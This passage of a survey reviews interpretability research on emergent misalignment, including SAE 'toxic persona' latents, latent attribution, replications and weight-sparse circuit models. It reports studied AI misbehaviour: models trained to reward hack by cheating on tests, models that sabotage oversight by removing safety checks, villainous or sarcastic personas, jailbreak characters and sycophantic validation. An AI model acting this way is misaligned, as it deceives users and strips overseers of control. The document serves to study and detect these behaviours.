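Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment in o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, without showing it any bad answers. They used reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the answers the model tries, and set the grader to reward wrong advice or insecure code. The effect was stronger in a helpful-only version of o3-mini, and one run, on health, collapsed and never became misaligned. A score carries far less information than a written example, so they argued that broad misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. The retrained models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were playing another character,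 such as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT", which hinted at what that representation might be.

### Model diffing, step by step

Wang and colleagues looked for that representation by comparing GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning, a method they call *model diffing*. They used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, 64 of them active on each token. They had trained the SAE on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, which has been pre-trained on a huge body of text but not yet trained as a chat assistant. They chose the base model because they expected the important concepts to form during pre-training.

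1. They ran the original and the fine-tuned models on the 44 questions and averaged each latent's activation. They ranked the latents by how much they had risen, on average, across nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000. The number of a latent is its rank, so latent #10 had the tenth-largest rise.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 in turn, at every token and always at the same strength, 0.4 times the typical size of an activation. They kept the 40 that made the answers most misaligned.
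3. For each of the 40 they tried 15 strengths, and used the highest at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent. They kept the ten with the strongest effect, and checked that subtracting these directions made the misaligned models behave better.
4. They read the texts that activate each of the ten most strongly, to work out what it represents.

The steering is essential because a latent's activation can increase for reasons unrelated to malice. None of the nine latents whose activation increased most is among the final ten.

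Latent #10 had the strongest effect. In web text, it fires on quotations from people the context has already shown to be immoral, including a German fighter pilot laughing about shooting at a crowd and a scheming character in Harry Potter fan fiction. In chats, it fires on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), especially those that tell the model to play an unrestricted character. When a jailbreak of this kind is compared with one of another kind, the latent's peak activation is higher on the unrestricted-character jailbreak 93% of the time. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" latent.

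Six of the other nine latents relate to sarcasm. Latent #89 fires on long passages of satirical bad advice, #31 on reported sarcasm, and #55 on sarcastic lines from fictional characters. Their directions are more alike than those of random latents but clearly distinct.

Steering the original GPT-4o with latent #10 raised its misalignment score from 0% to 57%, and its answers sounded like a comic-book villain's. Subtracting the latent's direction from misaligned models lowered their scores, almost to zero in the model trained on insecure code but less completely in the one trained on bad legal advice.

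These results suggest an explanation for emergent misalignment. A model that learns to predict text has to predict what villains and cynics will say, so it learns to represent such characters. Someone with bad intentions is more likely to give harmful advice about cars, so fine-tuning on such advice can reduce the model's error by strengthening a character it already represents. This also makes the character's other behaviour more likely. To test whether strengthening the character reduces the error, Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o with latent #10 and measured how well it predicted the training answers. Its error fell on every bad-advice dataset and rose on nearly all the good ones. This is good evidence that the latent is useful for the narrow task, which the villainous answers alone would not have shown.

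### How much the latents explain

Fine-tuning changes more than the toxic persona. Wang and colleagues tested the models on a larger set of 179 prompts covering specific kinds of misbehaviour, and compared the fine-tuned models with the original GPT-4o under steering. The table gives some of the rates, in percent.

| Behaviour | Steered with #10 (toxic persona) | Steered with #31 (sarcasm) | Trained on subtly wrong health advice | Trained on insecure code |
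|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 68 | 78 | 71 | 33 |
| Illegal recommendations | 54 | 43 | 84 | 14 |
| Made-up facts | 16 | 81 | 100 | 68 |
| Factual errors | 0 | 22 | 83 | 12 |

Steering with the toxic persona causes no factual errors, although the model trained on health advice makes them 83% of the time. None of the ten latents reproduces the full pattern of any fine-tuned model. Combinations of latents do somewhat better. For example, latent #55 is more active in models trained on obviously wrong advice, which also give more absurd answers. But the team concluded that it had a limited understanding of how latents relate to behaviours, and that going further might require studying circuits.

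The rise in latent #10 also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This result is less impressive than it sounds because Wang and colleagues had chosen the latent based on its rise in nine of the misaligned models, and the rest were copies of GPT-4o trained on closely related data.

The team ran a fairer test on a model that had not been used to choose the latent. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of reward hacking, here meaning code that cheats on the tests meant to check it. This model scored 0% on the 44 questions, yet latent #10 was more active in it than in a comparison model trained on honest solutions. The latent responded to something the questions had missed. In scenarios where the model could remove a safety check to reach its goal, it scored 45.7% for sabotaging oversight, compared with 22.9% for the comparison model.

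Another difficulty is that researchers have to know what misbehaviour they are looking for. They rank the latents using questions that elicit it, and measure the effect of steering using a grader that recognises it. Wang and colleagues avoided the need for such questions by ranking latents on the fine-tuning data alone, and the toxic persona latent and the three main sarcasm latents still came between 45th and 73rd. Someone reading through the top hundred could have noticed them, but couldn't have confirmed which latents mattered without a test for misbehaviour. The SAE helped to identify the mechanism behind a problem that Betley and colleagues had already found by asking the model questions.

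A direction of this kind can also be found without an SAE. Wang and colleagues cite concurrent work by Soligo and others, who subtracted a model's average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones. Steering with the resulting direction also turned misalignment on and off. But the SAE quickly gave OpenAI's team a list of separate, readable candidate directions, and the team reports making faster progress with it than with simpler methods.

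### Early warning and re-alignment

OpenAI hoped to use the toxic persona latent (#10) as an early warning during training. To see how early it would respond, the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 answers that mixed good and bad ones in different proportions. When only 5% of the answers were bad, the latent's activation rose substantially, while the misalignment score was zero for code and at most a fraction of a percent for health. The score didn't clearly rise until 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad.

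Each mixture was a separate training run, and the runs with 5% bad data ended without visible misalignment. In those runs, the latent indicated bad data but did not predict misalignment. It could still help developers decide which datasets to check, though the study doesn't report how often harmless datasets would cause a false alarm.

This kind of misalignment is also easy to undo. The team further trained the insecure-code model, which had a misalignment score of 17.7%, on secure code. After 120 examples, its score was 0.1%, because of a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%. Wang and colleagues call this *emergent re-alignment*.

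The recovery was less complete than the main score suggests. That score came down after 30 steps of training, but on the broader set of prompts, some kinds of misbehaviour hadn't returned to normal after 180. The model repaired with health advice also kept writing insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code, and its latent #10 stayed above the original level. Health advice seems to have suppressed the malicious behaviour without fully undoing what the model had learned.

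### The assistant persona

The original analysis covered latents whose activation rose. In August 2025, the team added an appendix to the paper about the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most, and OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* expanded on it in December. The latent that fell most, #−1, fires on clear explanatory writing of the kind in consumer guides. It is also the most active of all 2.1 million latents on the token that marks the start of the assistant's reply. OpenAI named it the "assistant persona" latent.

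Restoring this latent worked better than suppressing the toxic persona. When the researchers added the latent's direction back, every misaligned model fell below 1% misalignment, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. The other latents that could re-align the models all made them less coherent. The team noted that the comparison with the toxic persona is a little unfair, because they had picked the falling latents for their ability to re-align models and the rising ones for their ability to misalign them.

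Many of the falling latents also did little to make an aligned GPT-4o malicious when subtracted from it. OpenAI interprets the results to mean that training on bad advice strengthens the misaligned personas, which drive the bad behaviour, and weakens the assistant persona, which protects against it.

If narrow training can strengthen a bad character, it might also strengthen a good one. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that reward traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. On 44 of 53 separate evaluations, the model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training, and it did significantly worse on three. When the new conversations were all about health, the model still improved on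 17 evaluations unrelated to health. The model trained on the full range of topics also held up better when they later fine-tuned it on bad medical advice. These behavioural results fit the persona account, but they don't show that the assistant latent, or any other, is responsible.

### Latent attribution

Model diffing requires two closely related models, one that misbehaves and one that doesn't. It can also miss the most important latents, because the latents that change most may not be the ones that cause the behaviour. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupré la Tour and Mossing, 2025) described a way to pick candidate latents using only the model that misbehaves.

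Take a prompt and an answer $C$ that shows the unwanted behaviour. Let $L$ be the model's loss on $C$, which is higher when the model considers $C$ less likely. Let $a_t$ be the activations at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar a$ the average activations over many prompts, and $d_i$ the direction of latent $i$. If the latent helped to cause the answer, then setting the activations along $d_i$ back to their average should make $C$ less likely and raise $L$. Trying this for two million latents would mean running the model again for each one. Calculus gives an approximation for all of them at once:

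$$\Delta L_{i,t} \approx -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the activations change. The first bracket is the effect on the loss of moving one unit along the latent's direction, and the second is how far the activations lie above their average in that direction. If each unit lowers the loss by 0.2 and the activations are 3 units above average, removing the latent's contribution should raise the loss by about $0.2 \times 3 = 0.6$. A latent scores highly only if it could have produced the answer and was active. The approximation assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant over those 3 units, and it can be poor when the gradient doesn't.

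Dupré la Tour and Mossing averaged this score over the prompt and subtracted the score for an acceptable answer to the same prompt. They did this for 35 pairs of answers from a model trained on bad health advice and 148 pairs from another model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. In both cases they tested the top 100 latents by steering with them. More of these latents changed the behaviour than of the top 100 from model diffing, and their average effect was larger.

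In both cases, steering with the same latent had the largest effect of any latent tested, raising misalignment by 53% and undue validation of users by 40%. The latent is most closely associated with words such as "outrage" and "screaming", and it activates on long, heated political arguments. Dupré la Tour and Mossing named it the "provocative" feature and said the overlap surprised them. The latent also complicates the persona account, because it looks more like a tone than a character. Attribution finds candidate latents without a second model, but researchers still have to recognise the behaviour well enough to sort answers into good and bad.

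### Replications and the origin of personas

Others could not check the GPT-4o results directly, since OpenAI has not released the model's weights. Arditi and Chen, who had been working on the same idea in Anthropic's fellowship programme, found similar features in two much smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B (*Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, 2025). These included features for fictional villains, sarcasm and "evil" jailbreak characters. Removing ten of the features from one layer significantly reduced misaligned answers but did not eliminate them. To their surprise, the features also rose considerably after training on good medical advice, though less than after training on bad advice. A rise in such a feature may therefore be a less reliable warning than OpenAI's clean separation suggests.

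In the largest replication, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues studied four open-weight models and selected 126 features whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment. Steering with 25 of them caused misalignment. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Google's Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with 35% after fine-tuning the same model on bad advice. Features chosen at random from those that had shifted most had almost no effect. How far a feature had risen didn't predict how well it steered, which supports Dupré la Tour and Mossing's criticism of ranking latents by their rise.

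In some models, a persona direction accounts for only part of emergent misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, took such a direction from one Qwen2.5 model and added it to another that shared only its pre-training. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction. Removing a model's own direction roughly halved its misalignment. Costa and Vicente, in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose instead that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. Damage alone is a hard way to explain OpenAI's results, because restoring a single latent brought back a coherent assistant. But a model could both lean towards a villain and become worse at playing any character consistently.

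If pre-training creates these personas, it should be possible to identify some of the documents that produced them. Vetter and colleagues ran a million web pages through their models and ranked the pages by how strongly they activated 23 of the features that cause misalignment. The top pages included descriptions of villains on fan sites, stories of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces on many subjects. The companies have not published their training data, so the pages came from a public collection that probably resembles it.

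Fine-tuning on these pages did not reliably make the models malicious, even when the researchers turned the pages into questions and answers. The highest rate was 4.6%, in a model that was also incoherent 32% of the time. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same pages, Gemma 3 reached 10.4% and remained mostly coherent. New questions and answers based on random pages produced 4.0%. The subject matter therefore contributes, but so does the question-and-answer format or the machine-written style, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

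Wang and colleagues had seen something similar when they trained on people's real mistakes, such as wrong maths solutions and vulnerable code from public projects. This training hardly activated the toxic persona, and fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned as long as the model stayed coherent. Vetter and colleagues know of no case in which fine-tuning on human-written data alone has caused emergent misalignment. To test directly where the personas come from, they would have had to remove such pages before pre-training and see whether the features still formed, which they could not afford to do.

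## Models trained with few connections, and a second look at neurons, 2025 to 2026

Wang and colleagues had thought that explaining misaligned behaviour in more detail might require studying circuits. Sparse autoencoders don't make that easy, because they leave out the weights, and each neuron in an ordinary language model connects to thousands of others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried the other approach the Circuits team had suggested in 2020. They trained new models with so few connections that a person might be able to follow them, rather than taking a finished model apart. Leo Gao, who had worked on OpenAI's SAEs, led the project.

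### Keeping most weights at zero

The models are small transformers built much like GPT-2, and the team trained them on Python code. Training works as usual, except that after every update the training program keeps the weights furthest from zero in each layer's table of weights and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can come back if a later update makes it large enough. The share of weights kept shrinks gradually over the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

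Spreading a concept over many neurons takes many connections. Limiting each neuron to a few dozen, as in OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), therefore favors giving each concept its own neuron.

### Pruning a model down to a circuit

To test whether this worked, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. In one, it picks a single or a double quotation mark to end a string. In another, it has to keep track of whether a variable holds a string or a set, because Python adds to them differently.

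For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. They counted small units called nodes. A node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention layer, or a point where a layer reads or writes one number in the residual stream. Each nonzero weight between two nodes is an edge.

The search gives every node a switch. Turning the switch off fixes the node's activation at its average over the training text (*mean ablation*), so the node no longer carries information about the particular input. An optimizer adjusts the switches to keep the error on the task low while leaving as few nodes on as possible. An on-off switch has no usable slope for the optimizer, so the team substituted a smooth curve when calculating the updates. The target was a loss of 0.15, roughly what a model gets by giving the right token a probability of 86% every time.

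The resulting circuits passed two tests. The first was whether a circuit is *sufficient*, meaning that the model can still do the task when every node outside the circuit is turned off. The second was whether it is *necessary*, meaning that turning off only the circuit's nodes ruins the model's performance. The second test is needed because a small circuit might be able to do a task that the whole model normally does by some other means. Gao and colleagues concede that mean ablation, the method they used to turn nodes off, is an imperfect test, and that full confidence would require a stricter check of whether the activations matter only in the ways the explanation describes.

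They ran the same search on dense models that predicted the training text equally well. On average, the sparse models' circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges.

### How a model closes a quotation

The clearest example is the circuit for quotation marks, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It depends on an attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. The head compares one number (the query) from the current token with another (the key) from each earlier token. It then copies a third number (the value), mostly from the tokens whose keys best match the query.

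1. At the opening quotation mark, one channel of the residual stream represents a single quote and another represents a double quote.
2. Two neurons in the first layer read these channels and write to two new ones. The "quote detector" channel is positive for either kind of quote. The "quote type classifier" is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
3. At the end of the string, an attention head in layer 10 uses the quote detector as its key. The query is always the same positive number, so the best match is the opening quote.
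4. The head copies the classifier's value from there to the final token. A positive value makes the model predict a double quote, and a negative value a single one.

This is a much more complete account than the one the Circuits team gave of its curve detectors, which left many small weights unexplained. But it covers only this task. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that the two neurons and two attention channels have, and some of the nodes respond to other things elsewhere in Python code.

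### Predicting a mistake

A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one square bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head compares the average with a threshold.

Because the model averages open brackets over tokens instead of counting them, its result also depends on the number of tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1, so the model gets both cases right. But two open brackets among 40 tokens give 0.05, and the model should mistake the nested list for a flat one. The whole model made this mistake when Gao and colleagues tested it on long nested lists. They also caused the opposite mistake by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before a flat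 list.

The team used the weights to predict the long-list mistake, which nobody had been looking for, and ordinary dense models of similar ability made it too. This successful prediction is better evidence than the small size of the circuits.

The team explained the bracket circuit less completely than the quotation circuit. The bracket circuit's six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the team left out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, with 1,217 more edges. The team only partly explained a third circuit, which tracks the type of a variable. They had picked all three because they looked simple, and each took one researcher about a day.

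### Size, cost and links to dense models

Setting more of a model's weights to zero makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same shrinks the circuits and improves the predictions, so in principle larger sparse models could be both more capable and easier to understand. But Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more data improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

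An even bigger obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues write that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the leading models, and that fully interpreting a leading model this way is infeasible. They propose building sparse models up to about the level of GPT-3 and looking for patterns that recur in dense models. They also propose interpreting a leading model on only one important subject, such as deception.

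Either plan requires some link between sparse and dense models. The team trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a "bridge" before each attention or neuron layer that translates activations from one model to the other and back. The training aimed in part to let a computation start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other with nearly the dense model's original prediction. When the team changed the quote type in the sparse model from double to single and carried the change across to the dense model, the dense model's probability of a single quote rose steeply. A similar edit, to whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The dense model had only four layers, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether bridges would work on a large one.

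Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a second model. They approximate a table of weights $W$ in a finished model as the product of two sparse tables:

$$W \approx AB$$

This creates intermediate units, each of which reads from a few inputs through $A$ and writes to a few outputs through $B$. At the same accuracy, the method used less than 1% of the data rival methods needed, and its circuits generally had fewer active connections. It worked on Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, but Yan and colleagues replaced only one table there, compared with all 48 in the much smaller GPT-2 Small. Finding circuits this way takes far fewer resources, but few connections don't guarantee that a person can interpret a unit.

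### Explaining one weight at a time

Gao and colleagues chose their tasks in advance, so their circuits show only what a weight does in those tasks. In July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* whether a short description could cover everything a weight does across the training text.

They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model looked at those passages and wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions, each as a small program that marks the tokens where the weight should matter. To score a description, they restored the weight only at the marked tokens:

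$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{restored}} - L_{\text{intact}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

Here $L$ is the model's loss. If removing the weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and restoring it at the marked tokens lowers the loss to 2.002, the recovery is 0.8. The researchers then restored the weight everywhere except at the marked tokens, which should recover almost nothing if the description is accurate. To pass, a description had to give a recovery of at least 0.75 in the first test and at most 0.25 in the second, and mark no more than half of all tokens. These requirements guard against the overly broad explanations that had earned high scores in 2023.

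They tested four models: OpenAI's sparse model, two small story-writing models with the same architecture (one sparse, one dense), and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. The table gives the share of nonzero weights in the neuron layers that passed on a single sample of new text, and the share that passed reliably across ten samples.

| Model | One new sample | Reliably across ten |
|---|---|---|
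| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The story models are the fairest comparison, since Python code may be easier to describe than general text. Sparse training made about six times as many weights explainable in those models. The gap remained among weights with similar effects on the loss. Still, about 85% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model failed the stricter test, and a description that passes covers when a weight matters but not what it contributes.

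### Were the neurons readable all along?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that ordinary networks are mostly not tangled, contrary to what the case for sparse models assumes. He presented the essay as a working hypothesis. Cammarata had studied the curve detectors at OpenAI and started its 2023 project on explaining neurons, but by then he was at Goodfire, an interpretability startup.

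He began with the most famous examples from InceptionV1. In 2020 he and his colleagues had concluded that one neuron responded to both cat faces and car fronts without detecting anything they had in common. He now thinks it detects a V shape found in both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). He also rejects the team's reading of the car circuit, in which the model seemed to spread the car feature across dog neurons so that later layers could recover it. He writes that nothing in the later layers uses that combination, and that this was the only such circuit he ever saw.

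New experiments support the argument better than these rereadings of old examples. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements in network design but the same size and training data. In the last layer, almost none of the original's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% of the new version's. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks mix unrelated features because they run out of neurons, smaller versions should mix more of them. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories. For example, a smaller version had one neuron for many kinds of car, where larger versions had several more specific ones. This counts against superposition as an explanation for InceptionV1, provided that others agree on which neurons are easy to interpret.

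For language models, Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that count the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation separately. About 90% of the sides have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He contrasts the 90% with OpenAI's 2023 study of GPT-2, in which about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the study's most generous measure. The two figures are hard to compare because the models, the tools and the standard for calling a neuron interpretable all differ. Cammarata also warns that the 90% depends on how many weak activations the researchers include and on what they count as one thing.

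Cammarata explains most neurons that seem to detect a mixture of unrelated things as having started with one pattern and picked up related ones during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history explains the combination, but people can usually find a connection between two things if they are determined to. A better test is whether a description of a neuron predicts what it will do.

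Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on another Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote. Given a neuron's description, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This comparison is easy because random text seldom contains the near misses that exposed bad explanations in 2023. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description. This undid 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off, so the descriptions capture much of what the neurons do in the model.

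Tigges and colleagues also switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. They call this effect modest, but a small rise in loss can correspond to a large amount of training, as OpenAI found with GPT-4's SAE. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons really do have several unrelated meanings.

Some researchers greeted Cammarata's essay as a historic advance, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in his work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. But Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings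 of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because knowing what a neuron responds to is only the start of explaining how thousands of neurons together produce an answer. In the single-weight test, almost no individual weights in dense models had a short description. Goodfire, which offers a platform for analysing the inside of AI models, also stands to gain commercially if companies believe those models can be understood.

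### Goodfire at OpenAI

When OpenAI released the sparse models in November 2025, it compared explaining a model's computations in full with reading the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. OpenAI wrote that reading the reasoning is already useful for spotting deception, but that relying on it entirely would be risky because the reasoning may stop being informative. It said full explanations require fewer assumptions but had been less useful so far. Anthropic's interpretability team reached a similar judgement. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team was turning from complete explanations, which had proved difficult, to safety work that could be useful within 18 months.

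On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company: Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Under the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the assessors get some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and copies of models saved during training, depending on what each assessment needs. Goodfire's researchers are to analyse the models' internals to monitor training runs, find the causes of problems and improve alignment.

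Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz comments that this looks a lot like contract work, which is a fair description because the main audience is the company being assessed. OpenAI had earlier explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Altman promised in September that outside evaluators would have the same access as employees, but safety researchers told NPR that the new programme falls far short of that (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).
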